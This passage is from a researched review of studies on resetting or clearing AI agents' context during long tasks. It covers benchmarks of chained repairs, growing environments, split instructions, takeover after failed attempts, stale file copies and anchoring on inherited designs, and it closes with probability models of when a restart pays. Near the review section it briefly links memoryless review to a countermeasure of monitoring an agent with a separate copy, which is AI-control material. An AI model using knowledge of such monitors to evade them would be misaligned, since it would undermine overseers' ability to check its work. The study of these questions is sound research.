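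Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used an even simpler task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and in every turn it adds the number for one more word to a running total. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, made its first mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. When the researchers rewrote the history so that every earlier answer was correct, three much larger models, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100. For these models, neither the length of the correct history nor the number of turns did more than slight harm. Accuracy fell when the researchers put mistakes into the history, which is a separate cause from length and number of turns.

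### Repairs that depend on one another

*ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 26 web applications, provides much stronger evidence on current models. The agent gets a copy of an application with some features removed, and a working version that it can use through a browser but whose code it can't read. It must work out how the missing features behave and rebuild them. The features form chains. In a project-management application, for example, a user has to create an account before making a board, and make a board before editing a card. The number of removed features in a chain is the restoration depth, and a task counts as solved only if the whole chain works.

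The researchers ran nine models on 300 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved every task at depth 1 and 64% at depth 8. Claude Opus 5 fell from 96% to 32%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 92% to 32%. Every model did much worse at depth 8, though there were only 25 tasks at that depth, so each score there could easily be several points off.

Deeper tasks also produce longer contexts, so Kim and colleagues checked whether length could explain the fall in success. The median prompt grew from 47,500 tokens per step at depth 1 to 107,500 at depth 8. Most of that growth came by depth 4, but success kept falling after that. They then grouped the runs by average prompt size. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved by the runs in each group.

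| Average prompt per step | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6 | 77.1 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 24.2 |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0 | 58.9 | 39.5 | 30.1 | 22.5 |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5 | 68.8 | 33.3 | 25.4 | 23.1 |

Success falls with depth in every row, by 58 points in the group with the shortest prompts, so context length can't be the whole explanation. But at most depths, success is also lower with longer prompts. At depth 4, runs in the longest group succeeded 33.3% of the time, against 51.8% in the shortest.

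This second pattern may mostly reflect harder tasks. When Kim and colleagues compared runs on the same task, longer prompts were associated with slightly higher success (a correlation of +0.11). But those runs came from different models, and a capable model that inspects the application more carefully will both collect more text and succeed more often, which could hide some harm from length. The researchers observed prompt sizes rather than assigning them, so we can't tell from the table how the same agent would have done with a shorter context.

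Success also falls with depth by more than independent errors would explain. If Claude Opus 5 had repaired each feature with the 96% reliability it showed at depth 1, it would have completed about 72% of the chains of eight, but it completed 32%. Later features in a chain may be harder, or the repairs may interfere with one another. Agents also put less effort into each feature. Between depths 1 and 8, their average number of checks per feature fell from 34.6 to 8.5 for the working application and from 27.7 to 6.8 for their own version. A long context might cause this, but so might a tendency to stop after roughly the same total amount of work, however many features there are. A fresh context would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

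### The same task in a larger environment

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the instructions of 15 office-style tasks the same and enlarged the set of records the agent had to work with. In one task, the agent reads course pages and emails to compile a spreadsheet of final exams. A program generates more courses, announcements and emails until the agent would need to read a chosen amount of text, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model made 75 attempts at each length. The table shows the percentage that succeeded, along with each model's context window in tokens.

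| Model | Window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

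All the models did far worse as the environment grew. Some of the losses came from overflow, because the harness cut off the oldest text when a run exceeded the model's window. This particularly affected Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are better evidence for context rot. When the environment reached 128,000 tokens, their scores had fallen by 33 and 43 points, although their runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, far below their limits.

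Zeng and colleagues found failures in the long runs that rarely occurred in the short ones. An agent looking for certain products fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Another saw a vibration reading of 1.61 for a machine and later recorded it as 2.46. Others ignored an explicit instruction about the format of a file. *Staying on Task* (2026) describes a similar copying problem. When sorting long lists of identifiers, models began to get the identifiers wrong before they began to put them in the wrong order, so the errors came from misreading the text rather than misunderstanding the task.

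Although the instructions stay fixed, a bigger environment also means more work, so length alone may not explain all of this. An agent has to fetch more pages, match more exams to courses and write more rows, and one wrong row fails the task. The number of tool calls rose with the size of the environment up to about 96,000 tokens and then levelled off, even though there was still more to read. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as agents becoming "impatient" as the context fills. The levelling off resembles the falling effort per feature in ProgramDistill, where the amount of work also grew.

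Their attempts to shorten the context don't separate its length from the number of steps either. At 128,000 tokens, deleting old tool results raised GPT-5.2's score by only 1.3 points, or one run out of 75, and compaction lowered it by 2.7 points. But the harness applied these methods only when the context reached 200,000 tokens, which was more than the average run used, so many runs probably never triggered them. Letting the model write programs that call the tools and return only the final result worked better, raising GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3%. This keeps text out of the context and also replaces many separate decisions with one loop in a program, so either could explain the gain.

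### Adding text without adding work

A cleaner way to test the effect of context length is to add text the agent doesn't need. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split web tasks into two parts, with the second depending on the first. For example, a user might ask for hotels near an airport and later for restaurants near "that" airport. Between the parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context was 25,000 to 150,000 tokens long. The second part took no more work than it would have without these records, except that the agent had to return to the right website.

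At 150,000 tokens, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded 21% of the time, down from 46% without the inserted records, and GPT-4.1 fell from 44% to 3%. The agents often continued the latest unrelated task instead of the one the user had asked for. The researchers made that mistake easier by moving the browser to the last unrelated website. The inserted records were a strong distraction as well as extra length, and both models are more than a year old. Still, the experiment shows that a long history can sharply lower an agent's success rate when the number of steps it needs has hardly changed.

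*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* scores several components of each step separately in Qwen3 models. Inserting a block of irrelevant text before each step made the model lose count of the records in every run. The model had to carry this count forward from its own previous output. The same text had a much smaller effect, indistinguishable from zero, on how the model processed the current record. If this holds for larger models, an agent with a cluttered context could handle each step well while losing track of its overall progress. Keeping the count in a file would then help whether or not the harness also cleared the context.

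### Length and steps together

The work of Mittal, Kim and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues supports a mixed answer. More dependent steps lower success even when the context is short or its length is about the same, including for the strongest models of September 2026. More information in the environment also lowers success substantially, but LOCA-bench can't separate the effect of reading more text from that of doing more work. Chung and colleagues' experiment makes it likely that length, clutter or both lower success. Mittal's claim that the cause is step count and not context length is therefore justified only for short contexts and for the models in that study.

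Context length and the number of steps may also worsen each other's effects. In *MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark of linked subtasks spread over several sessions, every method did worse as the chain of subtasks grew. On web searches with histories longer than about 122,000 tokens, agents that kept everything in context declined faster than agents that looked up earlier results in an external memory.

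So an agent's failure on a long task is weak evidence that a fresh context would have prevented it. Mittal's result with shortened histories is equally weak evidence that resets generally hurt performance, because the conversation in those tasks was almost the only record of the current state. A coding agent's unfinished work is in files that it can reread after a reset.

ProgramDistill could be used to test the effect of a context reset directly. One group of agents could repair a chain of eight features in a single context, while another cleared its context after each feature but kept the edited code. Both groups would have the same chain depth and total token budget, so any difference in success would come from the reset.

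## Experiments on inherited mistakes and outdated information

Resetting an agent's context shortens it and also removes mistakes and outdated information. Results from Sinha and colleagues' running-total task suggested that mistakes in the history can do harm even when its length hardly matters. Other experiments keep the task the same and change what the model inherits, such as its own replies, another agent's failed attempt, or the discussion that led to a design.

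### Instructions spread over a conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits complete instructions into pieces and gives them to a model one message at a time. In one example, a boy wants 60 snowballs for a fight. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will need. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready, and later messages supply the rate, the target and the melting. Another model plays the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or no pieces are left.

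The 600 instructions covered Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school arithmetic, table captions and document summaries. Fifteen models attempted them, with ten runs for each combination. Every model did worse when the instructions were split than when it received the complete instruction in one message, and scores fell by an average of 39%. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Most of the conversations were also far too short for context rot. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) reused five of the six tasks and reports average prompts of roughly 260 to 310 tokens.

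The models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. Laban and Hayashi trace this to models answering before they have all the information, filling the gaps with guesses, and then holding on to their early answers after the missing facts arrive. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. Their replies were a third longer, which left more room for wrong assumptions.

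The part of the experiment most relevant to resets tested two ways to repair the damage. On four of the tasks, the simulated user ended the conversation by restating every piece in one final message. In another version, each new message repeated all the earlier pieces. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
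| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end raised GPT-4o's score on split conversations from 59.1 to 76.6, but the same pieces in a fresh conversation scored 90.9. The model had all the information in both cases, so the 14-point gap is a fair estimate of the harm done by the earlier conversation. About 41% of the split conversations failed without the restatement. The restatement fixed about 43% of those failures, while a fresh conversation would have fixed at least 78%.

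Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and then to start a new conversation with that summary. This is a context reset with a handoff note. The note in the experiment was ideal, however, because it contained exactly the facts the task needed and none of the model's own conclusions.

The effect also depends on the task. When the two models translated a document two sentences at a time, their scores did not fall, because they could handle each part separately. An agent usually receives its whole task at the start, so much of the 39% drop may not apply to agents, but the models' reliance on early answers is more likely to. For example, a coding agent that guesses the wrong cause of a bug on its fifth step may spend the next forty steps building on that guess.

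Newer models still show the drop. Laban's team found an average loss of 33% for models from GPT-5 onward, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds a similar drop in question answering, whether or not a search system supplies documents.

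### How much harm a model's own replies do

A split conversation contains both scattered instructions and the model's own replies to them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated the effects of the two. They first repeated the split conversations with five models, and the loss ranged from 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. They then replaced each of the model's earlier replies in the finished conversations with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages word for word, and had the model write its final answer again.

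This raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering only about a seventh of the average loss. The small average gain combines large gains and losses. On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It raised scores on tool calls by 22.3 points and lowered them on programming by 13.3, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower without its replies, while the other four models scored higher.

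Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model that is unsure of an answer may get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The researchers repeated 60 of their most influential edits, and only 43 had the same type of effect in all three runs, even with the models set to vary their output as little as possible.

To control for length, Li and colleagues also ran 264 conversations in which they repeated the word "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the short replacement, so it came from removing the content of the old replies rather than from shortening the conversation.

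They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the split had hurt performance. On average, 57.6% of the replacements changed nothing, 31.5% improved the result and 10.8% made it worse. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, changing a single reply turned failure into success in 48.4% of the conversations. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to its effect, so a harness that drops the oldest turns would often miss the harmful ones. Some improvement on a second try was to be expected, though, because the researchers chose conversations that had already gone badly.

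All of these conversations are simulated, but *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used logs of real chats. Four models, including GPT-5.2, continued the chats with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 compared their replies with those written with the full history. The replies were often better when a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply, and often about as good when only the latest exchange was kept. They were substantially worse when all the history was deleted, although 36.4% of the later user messages made sense without it.

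In one of these chats, a user asked for code that analysed data with one method and later asked for a different method. With its old code still in the context, the model copied a setting that belonged to the first method and introduced a bug, but it got the new version right without the old code. A one-sentence summary would probably have prevented the error too, because it would have recorded the request without the setting. The main experiment is weaker evidence about how a model responds to its own mistakes, because the earlier replies in its logs came from other models.

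*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the root cause of the performance loss is a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than a lack of capability. That fits the finding that removing the model's replies recovers only a small part of the loss. A reset is more likely to work when the fresh context also states the whole task clearly, as the consolidated prompt does.

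### Resets triggered by uncertainty

Khalid and colleagues built a reset that triggers itself. At every token, a model assigns probabilities to all the tokens that could come next. Entropy measures how widely it spreads them:

*H* = −Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*)

Here *P*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and higher when many tokens are plausible. ERGO averages entropy over each reply and compares the result with the previous reply's average. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the model rewrites the user's messages so far as a single prompt. A new instance of the model answers that prompt with no other history, and the conversation continues from there. This discards the model's own replies, which the researchers acknowledge could lose important steps in more open-ended conversations.

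On the five tasks, GPT-4o's average score was 75.6 with these resets, against 51.4 in ordinary split conversations and 79.2 with all the pieces in one message. Resets can't account for all of this gain. Khalid and colleagues report that GPT-4o triggered a reset about once every 51 pieces. A question has about 6 pieces, so at most one conversation in eight or nine contained a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a complete success, the average would have risen by only about 12 points, half the reported gain. Much of the rest may come from the baseline, which they took from Laban and Hayashi's results instead of rerunning it on their own sample of questions.

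Llama-3.1-8B reset about once every 5 pieces, so the resets themselves could explain its gains. Khalid and colleagues used this model to compare their entropy trigger with resets at random points and resets after every fifth piece. On database queries, the trigger gained 40.0 points over the split baseline and the fixed schedule gained 26.1, but the trigger also reset more than twice as often. On tool calls, the trigger reset less often than either alternative and gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the fixed schedule and 4.5 for random resets. With only 50 questions per task, the trigger's 4-point lead over the fixed schedule is small. Resetting at any rise in entropy did no better than resetting at the chosen threshold, and sometimes did worse.

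These results suggest that well-timed resets work better than resets on a fixed schedule, though only in one weak model on very short conversations. They also suggest that scheduled resets are not necessarily harmful when the fresh context receives all the requirements. Both conclusions are much less certain because the researchers did not run their own baseline.

### Taking over a failed attempt

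Agents inherit changed files and programs as well as text. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which agents take over after another agent has failed. GPT-4o-mini first attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line, and five stronger models then continued from its failed attempts. These models solved an average of 26.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks from a clean start, but only 11.2% after taking over a failed attempt.

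Part of this fall may come from the choice of tasks. The lower figure covers only tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed, while the higher one appears to cover the whole benchmark, including easier tasks. This difference could explain the whole fall only if GPT-4o-mini had solved at least 17% of the benchmark, which is unlikely because GPT-5 solved only 20.2% from a clean start.

Letta also varied how much the new agent received:

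- With only the leftover environment and no account of what had happened, agents did worse than from a clean start.
- With the environment and a summary of the previous agent's actions, they did worse again.
- With the environment and the full history of actions, they did worst.

The agents that inherited only the environment were in the same position as an agent after a context-and-notes reset. They did better than agents that also received a handoff note but worse than agents with a clean start, so clearing the context and notes did not undo the earlier mistakes. A full restart would have been the best choice on these tasks.

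The ranking of the models also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best from a clean start, with 34.8%, but came third when taking over a failed attempt, while GPT-5 moved into first place. Whether an agent needs a fresh context may therefore depend on how well its model handles a flawed history, which can change with each new model.

Letta sells software that manages agents' memory, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need help with their history. It reports the order of the three settings without their scores, so readers can't tell how much harm the summary did. The test is also biased towards forgetting, because every history in it comes from a weak agent that failed. In a working harness, the agent's last fifty steps may or may not have been a mistake, and a reset on a fixed schedule would clear good histories as well as bad ones.

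### Interrupting a task in progress

*ContinuityBench* more closely resembles the case of an agent that resets on a schedule, because it interrupts agents at controlled points whether or not they are failing. The agents, built on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, worked on three benchmarks that cover customer service, everyday apps and the command line. After the interruption, they resumed from the current state of the environment with no earlier context, a structured summary, or the summary and the full history of actions.

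Interruption lowered average success by about a third, from 41.7% to 28.0%. This is the clearest evidence in this group of experiments that clearing an agent's context can substantially reduce its success rate. The average appears to combine all three amounts of context, so the drop should be smaller after a reset with the best handoff and larger after one with the worst.

The summary alone did better than the summary plus the full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption. This is weak evidence for shorter handoffs, because if the two were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the summary about 24% of the time. It is better evidence against the view that an agent should always do better with a complete record. The paper lists "over-steering from richer context" among the causes of failure.

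A resumed agent can also waste effort even when it succeeds. A strong agent may finish the task without a handoff note, but it first has to work out what its predecessor did. *Handoff Debt* (2026) defines this wasted effort as the extra work an agent has to do because the handoff contained too little information, and measures it in steps and tokens. Its main comparisons vary only the handoff, keeping the first agent, the point of interruption, the files and the second agent's model constant. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) instead keeps the history and the handoff point constant and compares the models that take over.

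These designs are better suited to measuring what an agent ordinarily loses in a reset than a test that starts from failed attempts. Letta's result is still relevant to agents that have clearly gone wrong. In web research, for example, failed searches can pile up in the context in much the same way. Whether scheduled resets help overall therefore depends partly on how often they happen when an agent has gone wrong, and on how much an agent that was doing well loses at each reset.

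### Outdated copies of files

Coding agents accumulate outdated copies of files because the harness usually adds the whole file to the history each time the agent reads one, and that copy stays there after the agent edits the file. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to edit a file using an outdated copy. The edit failed because the text it was supposed to replace no longer existed, and the agent had to read the file again. The paper also reports that 26% of the file reads by an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 were repeats.

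Their harness keeps file contents out of the history. When the agent asks for a file, the harness records only the file's name. Before each step, it reads the current version of every listed file and places it at the end of the prompt. The agent therefore sees at most one copy of each listed file, and it is up to date. The rest of the history stays, so this changes much less than a reset does.

Zheng and colleagues compared the two ways of handling files on 573 software tasks from two benchmarks. The table shows the average number of steps on one of them, SWE-PolyBench Verified, and the percentage of tasks solved across both.

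| Model | Steps, ordinary history | Steps, CORVUS | Solved, ordinary history | Solved, CORVUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.9 | 11.4 | 19.2 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0 | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 22.6 | 19.2 | 20.1 | 21.1 |

The agents needed fewer steps with all four models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they read half as many tokens on this benchmark, and the average cost per task fell from $5.27 to $2.62. But success rates hardly changed, differing by at most 1.4 percentage points, or about eight of the 573 tasks. On these tasks, stale copies wasted effort and money without making agents fail more often.

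One reason may be that the mistakes they cause are easy to notice. An edit that refers to missing text produces an error message, and the agent reads the file again. Other stale information produces no error. An agent may remember that the tests passed when a later edit has broken them, or a developer may change a file while the agent is working on it. Zheng and colleagues expect their method to help when people and agents edit the same files, but they did not test this.

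The results also weaken the case for resetting coding agents just to remove outdated file contents. A reset would also remove the agent's reasoning about the task, and the fresh agent would have to read the files again. Refreshing the files avoids both problems. The researchers also tested two common ways of shortening the context, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 382 tasks of SWE-PolyBench Verified. Both solved slightly fewer tasks than the ordinary agent, which solved 39.9%. An agent that dropped its oldest turns solved 38.0%, and one that summarized its history solved 39.5%.

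### Designs handed on by another team

Inherited material can do harm even when it is correct and up to date, because it can keep an agent from considering alternatives. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) had teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents design software for ten tasks, such as a database engine or a rate limiter, which restricts how often users can call a service. Some teams received material from an earlier team that had worked on the same problem, and others did not. Another copy of the model scored each team on the share of known design trade-offs it discussed.

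The effect of seeing an earlier team's work depended heavily on the task. Without help, teams designing a rate limiter discussed only 3% of the known trade-offs and went straight to the standard solution. They covered 59% with a transcript of an earlier team's discussion, and 70% with a list of the options that team had rejected. Teams designing a tool for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers, covered 48% by themselves and only 26% with a transcript. The paper calls this reversal a crossover effect and attributes it to anchoring, the tendency of agents to favour the first idea they see. Anchoring helps teams that would otherwise settle for the default, but hurts teams that would have explored alternatives anyway.

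Vigraham tested 60 combinations of task and inherited material. Seven improved coverage significantly and eleven reduced it, but six of the seven improvements were on the rate limiter. Vigraham proposes that a single trial without context can predict whether context will help, because coverage without context correlated at −0.82 with the best improvement. That correlation depends mostly on the rate limiter, and is only about −0.23 across the other nine tasks. When Vigraham made teams less exploratory by prescribing a solution in the prompt, the relationship disappeared.

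The form of the inherited material mattered more consistently. Full transcripts significantly reduced coverage on five of the ten tasks, and the earlier team's finished code did so on four. Neither the short list of decisions that team had considered, with the options and reasons, nor the list of rejected options significantly reduced coverage on any task. A handoff note that records options and reasons may therefore be safer than the complete discussion.

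These results cover only how many trade-offs the teams discussed, not whether the designs were good. An agent halfway through building a system also shouldn't reopen every decision its predecessor made. Anchoring on the agreed design usually helps such an agent, and forgetting it could lead to a system with two incompatible halves.

### Checking work in a new session

If a model's earlier reasoning anchors it, the model may also be worse at finding errors in its own work while that reasoning is still in the context. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work containing 150 known errors. It compared four ways of reviewing them:

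- a review in the session that produced the work, with the full history
- a second review in the same session, with the first one visible
- a review in a new session that received the work and the original request
- a review in a new session that received only the work

The original analysis found an advantage for the new session that received only the work, but tested it on only the first of several runs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of real errors the reviewer found with the share of its reported errors that were real. The new session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (*p* = 0.26). The new session ranked first among the four ways of reviewing only in the first run.

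This is a weak test. The new session could not see the original request, so the benefit of forgetting the earlier reasoning may have offset the harm of not knowing what the user wanted. The session that ran the experiment also saved only its own summaries of the results, without the models' raw output, so nobody can check the scoring against what the reviewers wrote.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that, in a related experiment by the same author, a second round of review lowered performance and raised the number of false alarms by 62%. Harness designers who use a separate agent to evaluate work, as Anthropic has done, therefore can't count on the fresh context alone to improve the evaluation.

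Reviewers without the history did not do measurably worse than reviewers with it, although both kinds performed poorly. This is the more relevant result for safety because one of Mallen's countermeasures is to monitor an agent with a separate copy that has no memory.

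## When a restart should beat carrying on, in theory

Removing an agent's history fixed some failures in these experiments and caused others. Two simple probability models predict when a reset should help and when it should hurt. One treats a reset as an interruption in a single long task, which the fresh agent has to continue, and the other treats it as a new attempt at the same task. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless attributed to a named study.

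### Compounding errors

In Mittal's simple model, where every step must succeed, a run of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. Splitting the run in half doesn't change this, because 0.99<sup>50</sup> × 0.99<sup>50</sup> = 0.99<sup>100</sup>. A handoff that loses anything the agent needs would lower the probability of success.

If the growing context lowers reliability to 0.98 for the last 50 steps, the probability of success falls to 0.99<sup>50</sup> × 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 0.22. A reset at step 50 that restores reliability to 0.99 would raise the probability of success to 0.37 if the fresh agent had everything it needed. If the handoff keeps the needed state intact with probability *h*, and the task fails otherwise, the agent succeeds with probability 0.37*h*. The reset therefore improves the chance of success only when *h* is above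 about 0.60.

More generally, let *m* be the number of steps left, *r*<sub>old</sub> the reliability if the agent continues, and *r*<sub>new</sub> the reliability after a reset. The reset pays when

*h* > (*r*<sub>old</sub> / *r*<sub>new</sub>)<sup>*m*</sup>

The threshold falls as more work remains. With the same reliabilities, the handoff must succeed at least 90% of the time if 10 steps are left, but only 36% of the time if 100 are left. The threshold rises if the fresh agent needs extra steps to reconstruct the state of the task. Ten such steps would raise it from 60% to 67% in the original example.

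A harness that resets on a schedule risks a bad handoff at each reset. Clearing the context every 10 steps requires nine handoffs in a 100-step task. If each one works with probability 0.98, all nine work with probability 0.83. An agent whose reliability would have stayed at 0.99 per step without resets then succeeds 31% of the time instead of 37%. But the schedule still helps an agent whose reliability would have dropped to 0.98 halfway through, because without resets that agent would succeed only 22% of the time.

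These calculations assume that the context causes the drop in reliability. Mittal measured a fall in per-step accuracy, but that fall doesn't show that the context was the cause. The model also treats every mistake as fatal, but agents often notice and repair mistakes, which makes carrying on more attractive than the formula suggests.

### When to give up on an attempt

Computer scientists have long studied restarts for algorithms whose running time varies because they make random choices. According to *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007), restarting saves time if, at some point in a run, the expected remaining time is longer than the expected time of a fresh run. This often happens when running times are heavy-tailed, meaning that most runs finish quickly but a few take extremely long. According to the same paper, Luby and colleagues (1993) proved that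 restarting at one fixed interval is best when the distribution of running times is known. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) describes their schedule for unknown distributions, which takes at most a logarithmic factor longer. According to the 2017 paper, a badly chosen schedule can also be much worse than never restarting.

An agent has a limited budget and may never succeed, so the probability of success matters more than the expected time. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work out the comparison for coding agents. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds within *t* model calls. With *b* calls left, a fresh attempt succeeds with probability *F*(*b*). An attempt that has already used *t* calls without success will succeed with probability

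[*F*(*t* + *b*) − *F*(*t*)] / [1 − *F*(*t*)]

The agent should restart if *F*(*b*) is larger. For example, suppose the budget is 30 calls, half of all attempts succeed within 10 calls, and the rest never do. One long run succeeds 50% of the time, and restarting every 10 calls succeeds 87.5% of the time. If every attempt instead needs exactly 12 calls, the long run always succeeds and restarting every 10 calls never does. Jain and Vedam prove that no fixed restart point is best in all such cases. They also show that an agent's record can look identical in both cases until it has to decide whether to restart.

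In one experiment, researchers had two models each make five 30-call attempts at each of seven programming problems, then used the recordings to calculate what restarts would have done. Restarting after 16 calls would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's estimated success rate by 2.29 points, with all of the gain coming from a single failed attempt. The same rule would have lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's estimated rate by 42.29 points, because many of its successes came after call 16.

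A harness could instead restart only when a monitor predicts failure, but accurate predictions are not enough. Let *q* be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if left alone, and *p* the chance that a fresh one would succeed with the remaining budget. If the monitor stops a share *τ* of the failing attempts and a share *φ* of the successful ones, restarts change the success rate by

(1 − *q*)*τp* − *qφ*(1 − *p*)

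In Jain and Vedam's example, *q* is 0.5, and the monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly stops 10% of successes. Restarts then lower the success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh attempts never work, and raise it by 35 points if they work 80% of the time. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference depends on whether a fresh attempt can succeed where the old one was failing.

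Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, directly measured how often an agent could still succeed from different points in failed runs, by resuming the runs many times from those points. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. In an offline calculation, restarting as soon as a fresh run was worth sufficiently more than continuing raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step that a judge model marked as the first mistake lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. Finding the better restart point took an average of 331 extra runs per failure, so a harness could not use this method, but other restart rules can be compared against it.

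### Resets as repeated attempts

Su and colleagues use the idea of repeated attempts to explain why discard-all can beat full retention on web searches. If the harness clears the context several times within one run, it divides the run into *K* attempts. Let *q*<sub>*j*</sub> be the probability that attempt *j* fails when all the earlier ones have failed. The probability that all *K* fail is the product of these terms, so

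*P*(success) = 1 − *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>*K*</sub>

This formula is exact and doesn't assume that the attempts are independent. A reset helps if clearing a misleading history lowers the later terms enough. Su and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation of their results but haven't shown it is the cause.

The formula counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This works only if each failed attempt ends without a final answer, or if there is some way to recognize a wrong answer and continue. A search agent usually has no such check and stops at the first answer it accepts. *AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by writing the probability of success as *η* × *ρ*. Search efficiency, *η*, is the probability that the agent gives an answer before its budget runs out. Terminal precision, *ρ*, is the probability that an answer is right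 once the agent has given it.

A short attempt is less likely to reach an answer than a long run, but a reset gives the agent another chance. If each attempt reaches an answer with probability *η*<sub>single</sub> and the attempts are independent, at least one of *N* attempts does so with probability 1 − (1 − *η*<sub>single</sub>)<sup>*N*</sup>. The table illustrates this with short attempts that each reach an answer 35% of the time.

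| Strategy | Reaches an answer | Answer is right | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Two short attempts | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Three short attempts | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Four short attempts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Resetting does worse than carrying on when there is room for only two attempts, and better when there is room for three or more. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, small turn budgets likewise removed most of the benefit of resets. If the harness could also recognize wrong answers and make the agent continue, four attempts would succeed 62% of the time, so part of any gain from retrying depends on how well the agent can check its own answers.

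The higher precision of short attempts could come from less context rot or from easier questions. An agent that often runs out of budget will mostly answer the questions it can finish quickly. Feng and colleagues therefore also compare precision on only the questions that every strategy finished.

### Attempts that fail together

The calculation for four attempts assumes that they fail independently of one another. Feng and colleagues make this assumption for repeated attempts at the same question, and call it an approximation. The assumption is much less realistic when *η*<sub>single</sub> is an average over many questions, as in the table.

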